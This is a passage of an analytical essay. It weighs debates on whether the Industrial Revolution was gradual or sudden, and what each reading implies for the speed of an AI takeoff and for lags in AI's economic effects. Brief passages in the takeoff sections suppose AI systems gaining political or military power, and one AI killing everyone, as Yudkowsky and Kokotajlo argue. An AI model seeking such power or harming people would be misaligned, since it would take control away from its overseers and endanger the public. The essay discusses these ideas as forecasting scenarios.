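Cameron was also right that more than industry changed. In Harley's estimates, farming contributed more to productivity growth than cotton did. But few names describe everything about an event, and Toynbee himself gave changes in farming as much weight as changes in manufacturing.

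The point about Britain is a stronger objection to the name "the British Industrial Revolution" than to "industrial revolution", which doesn't mention a country. The difference in timing was also real, since well before the factories a far larger share of men worked in industry in England than in France.

Cameron's best argument is that a name taken from one case encourages people to look for the same event in other countries, as Rostow did when he looked for a take-off in each of them. In most of the European countries that Crafts studied, industrial growth did not speed up as Britain's had. But Rostow's mistake came from his theory of investment, and he could have made it whatever the period was called. Cameron would need to show that historians who avoid the phrase don't make the same mistake.

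Cameron (1990), in *La révolution industrielle manquée*, also blamed the phrase on Toynbee, "a youthful, naive social reformer, not a scholar", but the phrase's origin has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

### Hartwell's and Mokyr's replies

Max Hartwell, an economic historian at Oxford, answered in the same journal with *Was There an Industrial Revolution?* (1990), which called the question absurd. He based his case on the extent of the change rather than its speed, arguing that the differences between factories and farms, cities and villages, and rich and poor economies make the revolutionary nature of industrialization obvious.

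This is enough to justify the name if "revolution" means a very large change. It does not show that the change was sudden, because three centuries of gradual growth could also turn a country of villages into one of factories. Hartwell nevertheless listed "the great discontinuity", his own earlier phrase, among the descriptions that fit.

Mokyr writes that, strictly speaking, the Industrial Revolution did not "happen"; a series of events took place, and historians later found it convenient to name them. The name is useful if readers know roughly what it refers to. Biologists likewise keep using the word "species" while they argue about what a species is.

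Most readers know which period "Industrial Revolution" refers to, but the name probably also misleads many of them into thinking that national income jumped in the time of Watt and Arkwright.

Mokyr also defends the word "revolution" on factual grounds, writing that practically any economic variable changed far faster between 1760 and 1830 than in any period since the Black Death. He wrote this in the 1990s, and later research, including the Cambridge count and Broadberry's reconstruction, contradicts it for some of the most important variables. Output per person grew faster in the late seventeenth century than in the century that followed, and most of the movement of men into industry came before 1700. Mokyr's claim does hold for total output, population, patents and cotton.

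### Whether each generation saw its own worries

In 1984 the historian David Cannadine argued that accounts of the Industrial Revolution had reflected the economic worries of the people who wrote them. He distinguished four periods of these accounts.

| Period | Economic worry at the time | Picture of the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s to early 1920s | Poverty in the cities | A disaster for workers |
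| Mid-1920s to early 1950s | Slumps and unemployment | A series of booms and slumps |
| Mid-1950s to early 1970s | How to make economies grow | The first take-off |
| From 1974 | Slow growth and its limits | A slow and limited change |

The pattern is a reason to be cautious about the gradualist view, which became standard when growth was disappointing. But it doesn't show that any of the four pictures is false. A historian worried about unemployment may look for slumps in the 1810s and find real ones. Harley's correction of Hoffmann's index would have been just as right if he had made it during a boom, and Rostow's theory failed for reasons unrelated to his hopes for poor countries.

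People with the same worries could also reach opposite views of the Industrial Revolution. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes a dispute between 1890 and 1914, when British politicians were arguing about tariffs. Historical economists argued that protection had fostered Britain's early industry, while most other economists thought industry had flourished only once the old restrictions were removed.

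Coleman notes that supporters of Margaret Thatcher's governments in the 1980s celebrated the Industrial Revolution as a triumph of enterprise, and a new edition of Samuel Smiles's *Self-Help* appeared in 1986 with an introduction by the Conservative politician Keith Joseph. In the same years, Crafts and others were estimating that growth during the Industrial Revolution had been modest. The concerns of their own time seem to influence historians' questions more than their conclusions.

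### Four meanings of "revolution"

Cameron and Hartwell disagreed mostly about the name. Cameron said he was concerned with the name, not the process of industrialization, and Hartwell's case for the name did not depend on the process being quick. They could therefore have agreed on every growth rate and still disagreed about what to call it.

Other disputes look similar but are about facts. Mokyr quotes the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who wrote in 1989 that technological revolutions took place between 1550 and 1750 and again after 1850, "but precisely not in the period 1750-1850". Historians can test that claim against patent records, and the counts by Nuvolari and colleagues are strong evidence against it.

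Writers have used "revolution" in at least four senses, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

| Sense | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Cotton from the 1780s; total output from about 1781 | Output per person sped up only in the 1820s |
| Large | Total output grew about 2.6-fold between 1760 and 1830 | Income per person rose by only 20 to 30 percent in those years |
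| Irreversible | Income per person kept rising while the population grew | Nobody could have known this in 1830 |
| New in kind | Coal eased the limit that land had set on energy; invention continued | Coal use had been growing since the sixteenth century |

The case for a large change is much stronger over a longer period. At Crafts and Mills's trend rate, output per person in 1913 was about two and a half times its 1822 level. By then it was also clear that population growth would not wipe out these gains, as it had wiped out the gains that followed the Black Death.

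The sense "irreversible" has the best support, if it means only that the gains have lasted so far. "New in kind" is also well supported, although it depends partly on Wrigley's judgement that growth without coal would have stalled. Neither sense requires a sudden start. Most readers probably have "fast" in mind, which fits Lancashire's cotton mills much better than it fits British incomes.

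## What each reading implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Forecasters often treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI takeoff, the transition from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms the economy or surpasses people generally. A takeoff can be continuous, with fast progress following visibly from slower progress, or discontinuous, with fast progress arriving as a jump. The debate over whether the Industrial Revolution was gradual or sharp concerns the shape of the change rather than its length, so it does not settle how long an AI takeoff would take.

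### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the industrial precedent

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson, who devised the growth modes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 percent.

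Hanson expected the next transition to be fast. He wrote that it "would take a few years at most", and that the economy would then double every week to month. In IEEE Spectrum he called past transitions "seemingly unheralded", and in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) he had already said that his growth model more or less predicted a "singularity" within a century. But he doubted that a small group could bring about such a change alone.

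His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this was because tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. He added that the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated than those from the first life on Earth, mainly because competitors could learn from each other.

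The long series of improvements to the power loom during British industrialization supports him on this point. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, says that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Crafts's figures support the comparison, since steam never accounted for more than about a fifth of productivity growth.

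Yudkowsky replied that a trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He saw no reason for the old pace to continue if minds that ran a million times faster replaced those engineers. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not something humans have experience with". People cannot read their own source code, copy themselves and experiment on the copies.

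This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's projected doubling times, but it does not give us better ones. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that his approach could yield only "loose, qualitative conclusions". Hanson gave a 25–50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

Mokyr's loop, in which inventions prompt further inventions, is also a partial parallel to AI self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 1.001 others, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, whereas at 0.999 it almost dies out. The same arithmetic applies to inventions, but a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a round of eighteenth-century inventions took years. Growth can therefore be slow even when each invention leads to more than one other. The speed of AI takeoff depends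 heavily on how long each round of improvement takes, including any experiments and new chips it requires.

### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. If a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is useful enough to transform the economy, growth will rise before the very powerful AI exists. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes Christiano comparing this to "the Industrial Revolution, but 10x-100x faster".

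Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but a takeoff could pass his doubling test and still be very quick. Suppose the growth rate of world output starts at 3.5 percent and rises by the same factor every year. Output passes the test as long as that factor is no more than about 1.9. At that limit, growth takes only about five years to speed up enough for output to double in a single year.

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined an AI that doubles the speed of AI research, with the next doubling six months later, the one after that three months later, and each further interval half the previous one. All the doublings after the first would take a year in total, although no step would be a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It reports that Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff,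 expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years.

Yudkowsky argues that a precursor can have most of the technology without having a large share of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the brain structures humans have, but almost none of humans' effect on the world. He also thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep useful AI from raising output much. In 2021 he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until a powerful AI killed everyone within seconds.

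Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas companies do select AI for it. The steam engine fits his account of technology, since mine owners found Newcomen's inefficient engine worth buying more than fifty years before Watt's patent. But Newcomen's engine hardly affected national output, so a useful precursor can exist for decades without producing the early rise in growth that Christiano expects.

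Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the gradual view with a graph of British GDP, calling it "just a nice smooth exponential curve". Britain's growth rate roughly quadrupled between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so the curve may look smooth but is not a single exponential, which would have a constant growth rate.

National output can also jump while the technology behind it advances steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. For example, the AI part might start at 1 percent of output and quadruple every year while the rest grows by 3 percent.

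| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of total output in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% |
| 4 | 70% | 113% |

Output more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by less than 80 percent over the previous four years. This economy fails Christiano's test for gradual change, although both parts of it grow at constant rates. The arithmetic is the same as for cotton, except that cotton grew much more slowly.

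### From gradual to slow

A forecast based on industrialization depends on whether we carry over its length in years, in doublings at the old rate, or in doublings at the new rate. The table shows all three for four versions of the transition, the first two based on British output and the last two on Hanson's fits to world output. The column for the old rate assumes that the world economy now doubles every 20 years. The last two columns assume that the new economy doubles every year or every month.

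| Version of industrialization | Same number of years | Same doublings at the old rate | At the new rate, doubling every year | At the new rate, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rostow's take-off, 1783–1802 | 20 years | 3 years | 7 months | 18 days |
| Rise in British growth, 1781–1857 | 76 years | 13 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| World, sum of four modes | 260 years | 6 years | 17 years | 17 months |
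| World, adjustable switch | 430 years | 9 years | 68 years | 6 years |

Rostow's reading of British history is the sharpest, but measured in years it implies a takeoff lasting two decades. Hanson's adjustable switch is the most gradual version in the table, but the transition took only about half a doubling time at the old growth rate, which today is about ten years. Someone used to 3 or 4 percent growth might well experience that as sudden. Whether we measure the transition in years or in doubling times can therefore matter more than whether we choose a sharp or a gradual reading.

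The old-rate column varies least, from 3 to 13 years, but its figures are close because they come from four treatments of the same event, the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten gives a doubling time of about 25 years, which would make each figure in that column a quarter longer. If the next transition instead resembled the change from hunting to farming, which took about a hundredth of a doubling in Hanson's preferred fit, it would take less than three months.

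Some delays, such as training people or passing laws, don't get shorter just because the economy grows faster, which is a reason to measure a transition in years. The old growth rate also matters, because a new mode has to draw its first workers and capital from the old economy. Once the new mode supplies most of the investment, its own growth rate should matter more.

The two past transitions are not enough to choose between these measures. In Hanson's preferred fit, length in years changed least from one transition to the other, falling to less than a fifth of its earlier value. In his simpler fit, length in new doublings changed least, rising less than threefold. A measure that stayed nearly constant in both fits would be a better basis for a forecast, but none of the three did.

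### Growth without labour

Since 2025 some writers on AI have compared labour's role today with that of land before industrialization. They rely on Bouscasse and colleagues' final estimates, which attribute much of Britain's faster growth to the falling importance of land. AI that could do most work would let production expand without more workers, just as coal let it expand without more farmland.

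A simple model shows how much substitution this would take. Let output be Y = AK¹⁻ˢLˢ, where K is capital, including AI systems, L is labour, s is labour's share of income, and A is total factor productivity. If the number of workers stays constant and capital eventually grows as fast as output, then:

growth of output = growth of TFP ÷ labour's share

This has the same form as Tepper and Borowiecki's formula for sustainable population growth, which divides by land's share. The table uses an assumed TFP growth rate of 1 percent a year.

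| Labour's share of income | Long-run growth of output, percent per year |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 |
| 32% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 3.3% | 30 |

The second row assumes that labour's share falls from 60 percent by the same proportion as land's weight in Britain, which fell from 0.54 to 0.29. Growth would nearly double, but it would not explode. For growth of 30 percent a year, AI would have to replace labour almost completely or make productivity rise much faster.

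Labour may also be harder to replace than land, because people do many different things. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could become expensive and keep labour's share of income high, however cheap AI made everything else. AI itself needs people to design chips, build data centres and run power stations. How well the comparison with land holds therefore depends on how much labour that supply chain needs, which nobody seems to have measured carefully. In the 2020s labour's share had not yet fallen much.

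Davidson's Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth gives another reason for productivity to speed up. Until about 1880, population growth and new ideas sped each other up, as in hyperbolic growth, but this loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, higher output would pay for more of them, and the loop could start again. Davidson concludes that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers the objections that such growth is unprecedented and that new ideas are getting harder to find.

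In a survey that the report discusses, economists expected output per person to grow by about 2.1 percent a year until 2100. All of them saw at least a 90 percent chance that average annual growth would stay below 5 percent. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about how AI would affect growth.

On this argument, a gradual reading of history can make explosive growth seem more likely. If growth accelerated for thousands of years because people and ideas reinforced each other, AI could restore that process. If industrialization was a one-off escape from a particular obstacle, there is less reason to expect another acceleration, though AI might remove a different obstacle.

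### Forecasts from two past transitions

Hanson thought in 2008 that another transition was perhaps overdue. Ege Erdil, a colleague of Besiroglu's, drew a more cautious forecast from Hanson's data. He counted 8.9 doublings of world output in the hunting mode, 7.5 in farming, and about 10 so far in industry. He then assumed that a mode is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has lasted, but that nobody knows how high that chance is. On these assumptions:

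chance that industry lasts at least x more doublings = (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + x))²

The figure 26.4 is the number of doublings observed. The formula gives a 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings, or about forty years, and a 50 percent chance within about eleven doublings. Assuming a fixed 10 percent chance per doubling, Erdil estimated a median of around seven doublings, or 140 years.

He acknowledged that evidence about AI could shorten this. For even odds of a transition within two doublings, we would have to be about six times as likely to see AI in its current state if a transition were that close as if it were not. He judged in 2022 that the evidence fell well short of that, but this was before ChatGPT and later AI developments.

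Erdil also inferred that past transitions became visible less than half the economy's doubling time in advance, which today would be under ten years. If so, ordinary growth this year is poor evidence against a transition in the 2030s.

Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objected that two transitions are too few to show that history moves in a regular series of phases. Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue either, so any forecast needs a model. Both points are sound. Two cases can support a forecast with a wide range of dates, but the formula's precision comes from its assumptions.

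### Whether output would move first

Kokotajlo objects to any measure of takeoff based on economic output. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come before economic growth rises, because taking political power might require only a few very expensive AI systems, while transforming the economy would require many cheap ones and years of construction.

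His precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then that Western powers would dominate the world. If AI follows the same pattern, its decisive effects could come before they appear in growth statistics.

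A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* answered that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in Britain. The table gives the commenter's figures for population growth, in percent per year.

| Period | United Kingdom | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country is a better guide than the world as a whole, because growth should speed up there first, and he conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought. But he maintained that an observer could not have recognized a new growth mode until around 1700, after the point of no return had passed.

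The answer depends on the measure as well as the country. Crafts and Mills find a single trend in England's total output from 1477 to 1781, so someone tracking it would have seen no acceleration before 1700. Someone tracking output per person might have noticed the rise after 1663, but that was more than a century after Cortés conquered Mexico.

The conquests are good evidence that power can shift before output accelerates. They are weaker evidence that a single technology will shift power before it accelerates output, since the conquerors relied on ships and guns rather than steam engines or spinning machines. Spain, which conquered Mexico, was also not the first country to industrialize. Kokotajlo's argument about AI therefore depends mainly on whether AI can gain political or military power before businesses use it widely.

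## Whether AI is repeating the industrial lag

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Yet American productivity statistics for 2026 showed little clear effect from AI. Steam's effect on national growth also lagged behind its technical progress, by about 80 years according to Crafts. AI's lag could be much shorter if most of the causes of steam's delay no longer apply.

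### The argument for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy through the same stages as earlier general-purpose technologies, with similar delays. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also apply the word to electricity and the internet.

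In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt more deeply only later, for example by having software tailored to each user.

A better model speeds up some of these stages but not others. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need months or years to learn whether it helps patients. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI cannot overcome them by improving itself.

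They applied this even to AI that improves itself. Narayanan was more cautious in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. That exception matters because people who expect a fast takeoff usually expect self-improvement to cause it.

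The long delays before steam and electricity raised productivity give the argument some support. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) explains that such delays occur because engineers improve the technology in small steps, equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms need time to reorganize (summarized in the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*).

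Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the change could take a century. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), Lambert argues that society resists change more than in earlier eras, and that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. During the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, cotton gave people cheap cloth.

These precedents are less useful if AI eventually does most human work. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually. But he thinks that if AI replaced labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming, not a single technology like electricity.

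### Which causes of the steam lag apply to AI

Slow technical progress would explain little of any lag in AI's effects. Steam engines took about two centuries to become 15 times as efficient. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a 15-fold improvement takes about two and a half years.

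The cost of replacing old equipment also matters less to AI's users. A mill owner who switched to steam had to buy an engine and abandon a waterwheel. An office worker can try a new model on a computer they already have.

However, AI depends on data centres, which take time and money to build. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. He considers access to power and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. The buildout he projects for the United States would cost an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the country's canal or railway booms.

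Reorganization is the cause most likely to delay AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems, which is often high and cannot be observed directly by economists. They add that a 10 percent improvement in one task may improve the whole firm's performance by much less if the delays are elsewhere in the firm.

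AI can do part of the work of adopting it, whereas a steam engine could not redesign a factory. It can rewrite old software, connect databases and answer employees' questions. Suppose a firm needs nine months of technical work and then three months of approvals to adopt a new AI system. If AI cuts the technical work to one month, adoption takes four months instead of twelve. Further improvement in AI can save at most one more month, because people still have to decide who may see confidential records and who is responsible for mistakes.

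AI may also speed up its own improvement. Carollo and colleagues report that AI tools already appear to be accelerating research and development, including research on AI. Crafts saw the essence of the first Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", and an IMF article (2025) describes AI in similar terms. Faster invention would increase AI's eventual effect on growth, but it would do less to shorten the lag, because firms would still have to adopt each new invention.

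### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Surveys give very different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) estimates from Census Bureau data that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. At almost the same time, researchers in four countries surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, and American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of the businesses surveyed used AI. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in respondents and question wording. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks, and Soto and colleagues note that small firms, which are by far the most numerous, are generally less likely to use AI.

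Both surveys measure only whether firms use AI at all, which is a poor guide to output. Narayanan reports in his slides that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Todd gives a later figure, 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI raised output by a quarter in 5.7 percent of work, total output would be about 1.4 percent higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is just under half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

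Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported that AI had already raised productivity and expected further gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Some benefits may be missing from the accounts, or the executives may be too optimistic.

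### A fast sector in a slow total

So far, AI has affected national output more through construction and share prices than through its use. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how large the American economy would have been without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went to imports, and found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Including the consumer spending encouraged by higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

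These estimates leave out any gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". British railways had a similar lag. Construction peaked in the 1840s, but the railways contributed most to productivity after 1850.

Spending on AI is rising much faster than spending on steam did. British spending on new steam engines averaged about 0.08 percent of national income a year between 1800 and 1830. The increase in data-centre spending since mid-2024, at 1.3 percent of GDP, is about 16 times as large relative to the economy. Hidden investment of the kind described by the productivity J-curve could therefore matter more this time. If firms' spending on training and reorganization had risen by as much over the same period, official figures would have understated growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. But if most firms still use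 AI very little, they have probably spent much less than that on reorganizing around it.

Some economists think the national figures already show a gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of the J-curve paper, thinks the economy is entering the "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The economist Alex Imas at first saw no effect in the national data, but changed this view in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* after statisticians revised the figures sharply upward.

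The evidence against them is stronger. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 percent after an adjustment for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. One year of such data is not very reliable, and hidden investment would lower both figures. Still, if AI had made the economy much more efficient, total factor productivity should have grown by more than 0.07 percent.

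The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres.

The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each produces about four times the national average, so together they produce roughly 7 percent of output. The sector therefore contributed about 1 percentage point of the 2.17. At its average growth rate since 2010, 7.68 percent, it would have contributed 0.56 points, so the recent spurt added a little over 0.4. This calculation ignores workers moving between sectors. It also uses constant prices, which give too much weight to products that have become cheaper, as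 cotton did.

This resembles the cotton pattern, but AI may not be the cause. The information sector was already growing about six times as fast as the whole economy before the spurt, and new data centres raise its output per worker by adding equipment. If AI were transforming office work generally, finance and professional services should be speeding up too. Soto and colleagues grouped those two industries with information and compared all three with industries less exposed to AI. Productivity grew faster in the exposed group, but neither group's trend had changed much over time.

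### What growth in AI's share would look like

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd. That is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, close to the 0.4 percent of British national income that steam engines earned between 1800 and 1830. Revenue is a rough measure of AI's share because it includes foreign sales and the cost of computing that the companies buy from others, and leaves out other AI companies and whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

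In the table, AI starts at 0.3 percent of output and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. AI's output doubles every year in one case and grows by 30 percent a year in the other.

| Year | AI's share, doubling yearly | Growth of total output | AI's share, growing 30% a year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
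| 6 | 14.6% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

After two years, total output growth in the two cases differs by only half a percentage point, although AI's share is already more than twice as large in the faster case. In the slower case, total output growth does not pass 4 percent until year 15. Slow growth in total output today is therefore compatible with either a short lag or a long one.

AI would also go through the cotton pattern much faster than cotton did. Cotton output took 45 years to grow 23-fold after 1770, but an industry that doubles every year grows that much in four and a half. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not much like past technologies. However, doubling every year until AI supplies a seventh of output would require customers to find uses for it at the same pace, which Narayanan and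 Kapoor doubt.

### Errors about capability and errors about the economy

Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. The table separates forecasts about what AI can do from forecasts about its use and economic effects. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
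| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026, apparently |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
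| GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

The largest errors were in mathematics, where the researchers' median forecast now looks almost three decades too late. Forecasts of use and revenue were too low, but those errors were much smaller, and the forecast for GDP and employment was right.

This gives Narayanan and Kapoor modest support. If economic effects followed quickly from capability, some of them should have come early too, since AI arrived years ahead of schedule. But the forecast about GDP was easy to get right, because even with a five-year lag, few effects would have been visible by 2026. Todd expected most of the economy to continue as normal only "for a while".

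### What would tell a short lag from a long one

AI's share of output is one of the earliest useful signs. On the assumptions above, it would pass 1 percent within two years if AI's output doubled every year, but would take about five years if output grew 30 percent a year. Price cuts could hide some of this growth, so revenue needs to be considered alongside how much work people do with AI. Todd has forecast that AI will assist with 12 percent of work tasks by 2027. If that share stayed near 6 percent while models kept improving, the obstacle would probably be adoption rather than capability.

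Industries that use AI without producing it are a better test of the lag than the information sector. If the lag is short, productivity in finance, law and consulting should soon grow faster than its earlier trend, and the gap with construction and hotels should widen. Soto and colleagues also suggest watching for a lasting change in employment among workers exposed to AI, and for signs that investment in AI is raising productivity.

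Comparing new firms with established ones could help explain why AI adoption is slow. Steam spread faster among new American mills than among existing water mills. If new firms organized around AI grow much faster than established competitors, old systems and habits are causing much of the delay, which could last until those competitors change or close. If new firms also gain little, the technology or the products built on it are probably not good enough yet.

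National productivity data will be the last evidence to show whether AI is repeating the industrial lag. Suppose trend growth in output per worker rose by one percentage point in 2026, and output per worker typically deviated from its trend by 1 to 2 percent a year. If these deviations were independent from year to year, economists would need four to six years for an even chance of detecting the rise. They might still be unsure in the early 2030s, even if the lag had already ended.
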